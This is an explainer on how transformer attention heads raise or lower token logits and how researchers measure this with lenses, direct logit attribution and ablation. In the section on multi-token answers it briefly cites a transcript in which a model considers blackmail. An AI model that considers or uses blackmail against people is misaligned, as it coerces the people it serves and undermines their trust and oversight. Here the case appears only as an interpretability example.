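# How attention heads in transformers promote or suppress particular tokens across layers

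## How does an attention head raise or lower a token's score?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It processes them through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token. A last step turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model picks its next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers often use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

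Relative to the rest of the vocabulary, some heads promote particular tokens by raising their logits, and others suppress tokens by lowering theirs. Identifying these heads is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computation inside a trained network. The standard account of heads comes from a group at Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the algebra on attention-only toy transformers with at most two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then looked for the same structures in 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters over the course of training.

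### The residual stream and the logits

A token enters the model as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each position in the text. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to the stream, and then the MLP, a feed-forward block that works on one position at a time, adds its own. Because components can only add to the stream, a later component has to add the negative of what an early layer wrote in order to remove it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

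The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token y is called its direction, u_y. The logit of y is the dot product of u_y with the final residual stream. Because the stream is a sum and a dot product is linear, the logit is also a sum. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) write the logit as a sum with one term for each MLP, one for each attention block and one for the original token vector. The attention terms split further by head, so we can calculate how much a given head added to the score of a token such as "war".

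The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the results by their sum over the vocabulary.

Real models also apply layer normalisation before the unembedding, which rescales the stream by a factor that depends on everything in the stream at that position. Elhage and colleagues left this step out of their equations, reasoning that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights except for the scale factor. This simplification preserves the sign of each contribution, but recovering its size requires multiplying the factor back in.

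### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head does two jobs, and the main step in Elhage and colleagues' algebra was to pull them apart.

The QK (query-key) circuit determines which positions the head attends to. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with the key at position j gives that position a score. A softmax over positions turns the scores into attention weights α_j, which are never negative and sum to 1.

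The OV circuit (for output and value) settles what the head adds to the stream, given where it attends. Each position has a value vector v_j, a compressed reading of the residual stream there, and the head's output matrix W_O expands v_j back to the size of the stream. The head's output is the sum of these expanded vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. To find what one source position does to one token's logit, take the dot product with that token's direction:

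contribution of position j to the logit of y = α_j × (u_y · W_O v_j)

Since α_j cannot be negative, the second factor alone determines the sign. The OV circuit therefore determines whether a head promotes or suppresses "war" when it attends to a given position, while the QK circuit controls when and how strongly the head acts.

Attention weights alone are therefore poor evidence of what a head does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) ranks heads by the quantity above and gives an example of two heads that both attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a passage when the right answer is "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but writes at right angles to the direction of "Yuki", so it contributes nothing to the answer. The other has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3 logits. The weights must also sum to 1, so a head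 with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Elhage and colleagues found that some heads then attend mostly to a default position, such as the first token, where the value vector is small, so they write almost nothing.

The split also limits what a single head can do. Once the attention weight is fixed, what the head writes from a source token depends only on that token, not on the position that receives it. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and promotes both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Only another component can offset this by lowering the scores of the wrong completions.

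The formula gives the effect of a source position, and finding the effect of a word requires tracing the contributions back to the input. In the first layer, the stream at position j holds little besides information about token j, but in later layers it also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other positions. Ferrando and colleagues give a made-up example in which two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word. Half of the information at the first position and a quarter of the information at the second came from the word "upon", so "upon" is credited with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

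### A worked example

For example, suppose a toy model has to complete the proverb "All's fair in love and". Its vocabulary has two words, "love" with direction (1, 0) and "war" with direction (0, 1), its residual stream has two numbers, and it has no normalisation. Before the head acts, the stream at the last position is (2, 1). The logits are therefore 2 for "love" and 1 for "war", and the probability of "love" is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73.

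Now a head attends from the last position back to the earlier "love" with weight 0.8, and from there its OV circuit writes (−2, 0). The remaining 0.2 of its attention goes to positions from which it writes nothing. Its contribution to the logit of "love" is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, and to the logit of "war" it is 0. The stream becomes (0.4, 1). The logit of "love" has dropped from 2 to 0.4 and its probability from 0.73 to 0.35, so that "war" is now the likelier word, although the head wrote nothing at all in the direction of "war". (A head that does this to a word which earlier layers predict and which already stands in the text performs copy suppression.)

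A different head could have produced the same probabilities by raising "war" by 1.6. Adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

| | Logit of "love" | Logit of "war" | Difference | Probability of "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the head | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "love" lowered by 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
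| "war" raised by 1.6 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| "love" lowered by 1.6, then 3 added to both | 3.4 | 4 | −0.6 | 0.35 |

Promotion and suppression are thus relative. A head that adds 3 to every token's logit promotes none of them, so a raw contribution of +3 to "war" can't be interpreted without knowing what the head did to the other tokens.

### Why researchers report logit differences

The usual remedy is to report a logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a chosen rival. Any amount a head adds equally to both logits cancels out. The difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the words "A report about the Impressionists" and compared "has" with "have" as the next word. The model gave "has" 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a ratio of 22 and a logit difference of 3.1. Although neither word was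 likely, the comparison still isolates what the researchers were testing, whether the model makes the verb agree with "report".

When a token's probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in its logit barely changes the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama-2, gives the example of a prediction that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22 if all the others stay fixed. For suppression, the effect near 0 matters more. A head that cuts a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers its logit by 2.3, but the change would be too small to notice on a chart of probabilities. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models handle multiple-choice questions, argues for using logits because they reveal components that demote an answer, which can look the same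 after the softmax as components that do nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also warns that probability can overlook components with a negative effect. In its tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the choice of measure changed which part of the sentence seemed to matter, with probability giving more weight than logit difference to the last token of the subject.

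A logit difference also depends on which rival token is chosen, and it doesn't show which of the two logits changed. In the example, lowering the logit of "love" by 1.6 gives the same difference between "love" and "war" as raising the logit of "war" by 1.6. But the two changes affect other tokens differently. If a third word, "peace", has a logit of 0 that the head doesn't change, the probability of "peace" is 0.19 when the head lowers "love" and 0.05 when it raises "war".

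One can tell these cases apart by reporting the mean-centred logit, a token's logit minus the average over the whole vocabulary. With the three words, the suppressing head changes the centred logits of "love", "war" and "peace" by −1.07, +0.53 and +0.53, and the promoting head changes them by −0.53, +1.07 and −0.53. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, changing one token's logit barely shifts the average, so the change in its centred logit is close to the change in its raw logit. With only two words, the centred logits change by the same amounts in both cases, because lowering one word is then equivalent to raising the other.

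### Direct and indirect effects

A head affects the logits directly through its own output. Direct logit attribution, which projects that output onto token directions, measures only this direct effect. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, by changing what later components do.

Suppose a later head copies whatever token it attends to. It attends to "love" with weight 0.6 and writes (2, 0) from there, scaled by that weight, which adds 1.2 to the logit of "love". If an earlier head adds something to the stream that changes the later head's query and reduces the weight on "love" to 0.1, the later head adds only 0.2. The earlier head has then lowered the logit of "love" by 1 through the later head, even if its own output is at right angles to both word directions and so has no direct effect.

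In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found both kinds of suppression in a single circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, with the rest going to other tokens.

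Three heads late in the network, which Wang and colleagues call Name Movers, attend to "Mary" from the last position and write in her name's direction. Two others, the Negative Name Movers L10H7 and L11H10 (L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero), also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which directly lowers the right answer's score. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads, lower the score of "John" indirectly. They attend to the second "John" and write information into the stream that ends up in the Name Movers' queries. This steers the Name Movers' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary", so they copy "Mary" instead. The information includes which name to avoid and the position at which it first appeared, and position had the larger effect.

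The line between direct and indirect effects is partly a convention. Wang and colleagues counted a head's influence through later MLPs as part of its direct effect on the logits and excluded only paths through other attention heads. Taking the dot product of the head's output with u_y also excludes paths through the MLPs, so the two methods can give different values for the same head.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of indirect effect. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification or calibration, A writes to the output directly, and B reads A's contribution and boosts or partly cancels it. Replacing A's output with its output from another prompt changes the final answer in both cases, so this test alone does not distinguish them. Because of these indirect effects, the sum of direct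 contributions, though exact, does not predict what the model would do without a given head.

### Induction heads

The simplest promoting head with a well-understood mechanism is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely the next time A occurs. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat".

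A single head cannot do this in the ordinary architecture. At the second "cat", the head needs to attend to "sat", but nothing about the word "sat" in itself marks it as the right place. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. At the position of "sat" it adds information to the stream amounting to "the token before this was 'cat'".
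2. The induction head's key at "sat" picks up that information. Its query at the second "cat" matches it, so the attention weight on "sat" is high.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies. Attending to "sat", it writes in the direction of "sat", and the logit of "sat" goes up.

The previous-token head promotes the token only indirectly, by making the induction head's α_j large at the right position. The induction head's OV circuit then makes u_y · W_O v_j positive for the token there. Some models reach the same result differently. Olsson and colleagues report signs that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the previous "cat" and passes on its position, which the induction head then shifts forward by one.

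The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested their heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary word order is useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues used this behavior to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Their copying score subtracts the average logit, as described above, and discards negative values before comparing the attended token with the others. The score therefore detects promotion well but hardly distinguishes a head that strongly suppresses the attended token from one that doesn't affect that token's logit.

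How induction heads work is more certain than how much of a model's behaviour they account for. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's predictions improving as the text goes on. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large ones. A later paper, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), adds a causal test in somewhat larger models, though on artificial token sequences. It reports that setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced performance to chance in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while a model of 3 billion kept a little of its ability. Removing an equal number of other heads did little harm. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer theoretically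 in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

A head's behavior on random tokens does not determine its role in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that meet both parts of the definition of an induction head. In the sentences about Mary and John, their output mainly signals where "John" first appeared. The S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to make the Name Movers attend less to "John", so these two induction heads help suppress a name in this circuit.

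## How can one read which tokens a layer or a head favours?

The dot product that turns the final residual stream into logits can also be applied to the stream after an earlier layer, or to the output of a single head. One can then list the tokens that score highest and lowest. Both calculations need only one run of the model, but they are easy to over-interpret because much of a component's effect on the next-token prediction does not appear in the list.

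### The logit lens

The logit lens produces this list for a layer. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ at one position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h_ℓ.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding W_U, which gives a logit for every token.
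4. Apply the softmax and sort the tokens by probability.

As a formula:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped every layer after ℓ. At the last layer, it is the model's actual prediction.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. One prompt begins by noting that sometimes, "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", and goes on "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks low through most of the network and reaches the top only in the very last layers. This is the kind of repetition that an induction head should pick up, since "plasma" followed "people say" earlier in the text. The lens shows at which layer the score rises, but not which head or MLP raised it.

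Most predictions took shape sooner, and the final top token was usually already among the leading candidates by the middle layers. On a passage from the GPT-3 paper's abstract, early layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and later layers gave better guesses. After "model with 175", the top guess was at first "million" and in the end a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

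Conclusions from these readings depend on the summary statistic used. nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token after one layer, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, but it isn't symmetric, and two commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. The jump after the first layer was then far smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The first "plasma" in the prompt was preserved especially well, which may be how the model can copy it later.

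### Direct logit attribution for one head

To find out which component raised a score, researchers use direct logit attribution (DLA), but they first have to deal with the final normalisation.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. Subtracting the average and multiplying by the gains are linear operations, so they can act on each component's output separately. The division by σ cannot, because σ depends on the whole stream, so DLA keeps σ at the value it had in the actual run. If o is the head's output at the last position, ō is the average of its entries and u_y already includes the gains, then:

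DLA of the head for token y = u_y · (o − ō) / σ

With σ frozen, the contributions of all the components add up to the token's logit, apart from a constant that no component controls. This would no longer hold if we recalculated σ with the head removed, because the head's contribution would then include the effect of rescaling what every other component wrote. It would also fail if we normalised the head's output on its own, since a head that writes a tiny vector would get the same score as one that writes a vector a hundred times longer in the same direction.

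To rank the tokens for a head, we repeat the calculation for every token in the vocabulary, subtract the average and sort the results from highest to lowest. On this prompt, the head promotes the tokens at the top and suppresses those at the bottom. Both ends need checking because a head may only suppress. The head from the proverb example lowered "love" by 1.6 and had no other effect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "love" would be at the bottom with about −1.6 and all the others would be near zero, in no meaningful order, so someone who looked only at the top would conclude that the head does nothing.

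DLA and the logit lens are closely related, since the stream after layer ℓ is the sum of everything the components have written so far. But the lens divides by the standard deviation of the stream at layer ℓ, while DLA divides by that of the final stream, so the change between two successive lens readings is not exactly the DLA of the layer between them.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. The architecture does not guarantee this, because only the last layers have to line up with W_U, and earlier layers can use whatever directions suit the computation that follows, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. *interpreting GPT* gives a thought experiment in which a model rotates the stream at every layer and computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, but produces gibberish under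 the lens. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 does not rotate the stream this way because each layer only adds to it, which makes leaving the directions alone easy to learn, and because the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one prompt to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21.

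Their remedy was to train a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a fixed vector b_ℓ (together, an affine map):

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. According to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation, the correction is necessary because representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. With it, Belrose and colleagues' readings tended to converge smoothly on the final output and to predict the text better with each layer.

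Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it will use any early clue to predict that output, whether or not the model has computed it yet. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of their prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches by way of "Mars". The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In roughly the first third of the model, the trained matrix A_ℓ had almost no effect, and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Someone looking for the component that promotes "red" could therefore pick an early layer when a later head is responsible.

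### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Instead of training a map to imitate the output, they measured how the stream at layer ℓ influences it. Suppose one nudges the stream at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at position t and at every later position t′. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens uses the average of this matrix over prompts and positions:

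J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the same as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, though 10 sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests.

| Lens | Applied before the unembedding | Main assumption |
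|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Layer ℓ uses the same directions as the output |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix and fixed vector | What best predicts the output is what layer ℓ represents |
| J-lens | Average Jacobian | The average effect of small changes holds for this prompt |

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a word that appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, as with "Mars" above. They measured how high each lens ranked that word. The J-lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens by a modest margin on two and a substantial one on four. The tuned lens came last. They then removed each lens's direction for the hidden word from the stream. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others.

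However, through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best. Gurnee and colleagues see the J-lens's poor prediction as a virtue because they wanted to find intermediate steps. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which applies the J-lens to the recognition of dangerous requests, also warns against treating the lens's list of words as a next-token prediction. The list shows words that the model could be led to say, now or later.

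Applying the J-lens to a head's output amounts to replacing u_y in the DLA formula with J_ℓᵀu_y, the direction at layer ℓ that on average most increases the score of y after the remaining layers have acted. Unlike DLA, the result combines the head's direct effect with the average response of later components, and it includes effects on later positions.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, showed how much the answers to the two questions differ in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers. In one test, they gave the model a list of countries and capitals ending in "France" and tried to make it answer "Tokyo" by adding a direction to the stream at the last position. Across four such tasks, the logit lens's direction for the target word succeeded in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the J-lens direction did so only from layers 22 to 30 onwards.

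In another test, they left the last position unchanged and replaced the "France" direction with the "Japan" direction at the position of "France", so that the model had to work out the capital. The J-lens directions produced the new capital in 73% of cases at the best layer, and the logit lens directions in 2%. For questions about which company makes a product, the figures were 45% and 16%. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the logit lens direction is suited to setting what a position outputs, and the J-lens direction to changing the information that later positions take from it.

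Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian such as J_ℓ may not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, and illustrate this in four open models. They show mathematically that the lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across later positions and contexts. A direction whose effect reverses when the prompt says "today is opposite day" would partly cancel out in the average.

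Zahedi and colleagues' results fit this theory. When they tried the same swap on words in antonym and translation tasks, it succeeded at most 7% of the time with either lens's directions. Copying the whole stream at that position from another prompt worked 80% to 88% of the time, so the stream did contain the word's information. The J-lens ranked words with many dictionary senses, such as "flat" (24 senses), lower at their own positions than words with few, such as "decorative" (one sense).

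### Early layers

None of the three lenses shows much about the earliest layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three gave noisy token lists that hardly agreed with one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, puts the useful range of the J-lens in that model at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the early layers hold little content that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that the lens can't decode.

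Zahedi and colleagues measured the mismatch in Gemma-3-4B by comparing each word's direction under the logit lens with its direction under the J-lens. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. So in the early layers, the direction that the output uses for a word is nearly at right angles to the direction that later layers tend to turn into that word.

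DLA still correctly gives an early head's direct effect if the head's output reaches the unembedding unchanged by later components. But an early head may write a vector for a later head to use, and this vector can happen to point partly along the directions of a few unrelated tokens, which then appear in the head's list as a side effect.

### Vectors that later heads erase

DLA also counts what a head wrote as its contribution, even if later components removed it. For example, in gelu-4l, a small four-layer transformer, head L0H2 in the first layer writes a vector that seems to carry information about position, and six heads in layer 2 then write roughly the negative of it.

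The experimenters tracked the vector with the projection ratio (x · b) / (b · b), where b is what L0H2 wrote and x is the stream at a given point. The ratio is 1 if the stream contains all of b and 0 if the stream is at right angles to b. Over 300 samples of the model's training text, the median ratio was about 0 before L0H2 acted, about 1 from then until the end of layer 1, and close to 0 again after the attention heads of layer 2. For the combined output of the six heads, the median ratio was −0.90, so these heads removed about nine tenths of the vector.

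To check that the layer-2 heads were responding to L0H2, the experimenters subtracted L0H2's output from only the input to those heads' value vectors. This stopped most of the erasing.

They then wrote four prompts on which L0H2 had a large DLA. One was "I went to university at Michigan", after which gelu-4l gives "State" a logit 1.89 higher than "University". According to DLA, L0H2 made a sizeable contribution to this difference. But when they replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text, its DLA stayed the same, so the contribution could not have depended on "Michigan". When they ran the same check on the four heads with the highest DLA on these prompts, those heads' DLA changed sharply.

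The sum over all components is still correct, because the six later heads receive negative scores that mostly offset L0H2's positive one. Across about 30,000 positions, L0H2's DLA had a correlation of −0.72 with the DLA of what the later heads wrote in response to L0H2. The correlation with the DLA of everything those heads wrote was only −0.16, perhaps because much of their output is unrelated to L0H2.

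A negative DLA score is weak evidence of suppression on its own, because a head that removes an earlier vector also gets negative scores for whatever tokens that vector pointed towards. This case doesn't show how often that happens in larger models, since gelu-4l is tiny and the experimenters picked the four prompts to make DLA fail.

### Components that change the model's confidence

Freezing σ hides any effect a component has by changing σ. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found MLP neurons that act almost entirely by changing σ.

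For example, suppose "war" has a logit of 4 and "love" a logit of 2, so that "war" has a probability of 0.88. Now a neuron writes a long vector at right angles to both words' directions, which doubles σ. This halves both logits, to 2 and 1. "War" still ranks above "love", but its probability falls to 0.73, even though the neuron's DLA is zero for both words.

Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 small for neurons with large output weights whose DLA hardly varied from token to token. They call these entropy neurons because they change the prediction's entropy, or how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary. For six such neurons and 100 random ones, they replaced the neuron's activation with its average over a dataset of 25,600 tokens and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen. Freezing σ made no significant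 difference for the random neurons but a substantial one for the entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect.

A long vector can have little effect on the logits because the unembedding, W_U, maps some directions almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in them. The researchers also found entropy neurons in other model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

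Stolfo and colleagues report that on repeated text, induction heads use entropy neurons to make the model's prediction less certain, which limits the loss when the repetition ends. An induction head can therefore promote a token directly while lowering the model's confidence through a neuron, but DLA measures only the direct promotion.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies, which models tend to fall back on when uncertain. Since such a neuron changes many logits a little, the few tokens at the top of its list would poorly represent its effect.

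### Answers longer than one token

W_U has one direction per token, so these methods can only score single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this limit in a transcript in which the model considers blackmail. "Blackmail" is more than one token in the model's vocabulary, and the J-lens gave only "black". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the closest token it gave was "phot". Someone who didn't already suspect the answer could easily miss it from these fragments.

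With DLA, the problem is worst when comparing two candidate answers. If both begin with the same token, every head contributes zero to their logit difference at that position, and the answers can be distinguished only at later positions.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a workaround they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the model's residual stream at the end of those passages and, after some statistical correction, used the result as the word's direction. On 126 multi-step questions whose hidden word was one to four tokens long, the J-lens got much worse as the word got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. But the template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too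 early.

### Differences between models

Even where the logit lens gives sensible token lists, how they change from layer to layer varies between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) showed this by testing DoLa, a method meant to make models more truthful.

DoLa is based on the assumption that facts emerge gradually over the layers. At each step, it uses the logit lens to find the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each plausible token by the logarithm of the ratio between its final probability and its probability at that earlier layer, so tokens whose probability has grown a lot score higher. The original study reported results only for the first generation of Meta's Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models from seven families, using two tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite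 common misconceptions, and in FACTOR the model must pick the factually correct continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA score, without and with DoLa | FACTOR accuracy, without and with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
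| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

The TruthfulQA score here is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers. DoLa clearly helped Llama 1 on both tests and Pythia on one. In the other cases, it made little difference or made the results worse. Part of the original gain for Llama 1 came from how the first study calculated its scores. That study reported 0.64 with DoLa, which fell to 0.52 when Da Silva and colleagues turned DoLa's output into proper probabilities.

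They attribute the failure to the assumption that probabilities change gradually across layers. When they plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers by layer, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an early one therefore raises the scores of both kinds of answer and does little to distinguish them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plots include Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the two models that DoLa did help.

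Gemma 2 9B differed again, with its top token already at a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. Taken at face value, this would look like a settled prediction. Da Silva and colleagues note that Google trained this model to imitate a larger one, but they could not establish a cause. They also could not explain the other differences by the number of layers, the vocabulary size or other features of the architecture. A pattern found with the logit lens in GPT-2 therefore needs checking in each new model.

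### From a reading to a cause

A lens can show a word in the residual stream at a position where the model does not use it to produce the answer. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt ending in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Under the J-lens, "Texas" ranks high at the position of "Dallas" from layer 6, and it is the top word at the last position at layer 25, just before "Austin" takes over. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the position of "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". Over many such questions, swaps at the city's position could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time. But the model did not use the state or country at the last position, so it did not work out "Austin" from the "Texas" that the lens showed there.

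DLA has the same limitation. If a head has a DLA of +1.3 for "Austin", its output adds 1.3 to the logit of "Austin" on this prompt, with the normalisation scale fixed, unless something later cancels it. This is good reason to suspect that the head helps produce the answer. Testing whether the answer depends on the head requires changing its output and rerunning the model, for example with path patching, which limits the change to chosen routes through the network.

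A head with a direct logit attribution (DLA) near zero can still be important, since it can act through later heads, as the S-Inhibition Heads do. DLA can also miss important heads in studies of refusal, where a head can gate what later components write while adding little to any token's logit itself.

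## How can one show that a head causes the change?

Researchers who change a head's output must choose what to replace it with and which later components receive the change. Both choices affect the result.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a head's output with something that lacks the information under study. The simplest version, zero ablation, uses a vector of zeros. Because the later layers were trained with the head present, zeroing its output can put the residual stream into a state that never occurs on real text.

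Suppose a head writes 11 in some direction when the text repeats a name and 9 when it doesn't. A neuron in a later MLP switches on if the total in that direction falls below 5, which never happens in normal use. Setting the head's output to zero switches the neuron on and changes the model's answer for reasons unrelated to repeated names. Replacing the output with its average, 10, removes the information about repetition but leaves the neuron off.

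In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts but keeps what they share. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Lucy gave a bottle of milk to". They also computed a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

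Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. The head does produce this output on some text, whereas it may never produce its own average (in the example, it never writes 10). But a resampled output also carries information from the other prompt. In the example, an output of 9 indicates that no name repeats, whereas the average of 10 doesn't indicate whether one does.

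The right type of ablation depends on what one wants to explain. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend zero ablation if the explanation should include how the model decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should take that for granted. They illustrate the difference between ablation types with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection looks necessary, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection looks useless. Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods on this model, and none fully recovered the list of connections that matter under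 zero ablation. The methods used resampling, and all three recovered the list perfectly once Miller and colleagues changed it to the connections that matter under resampling.

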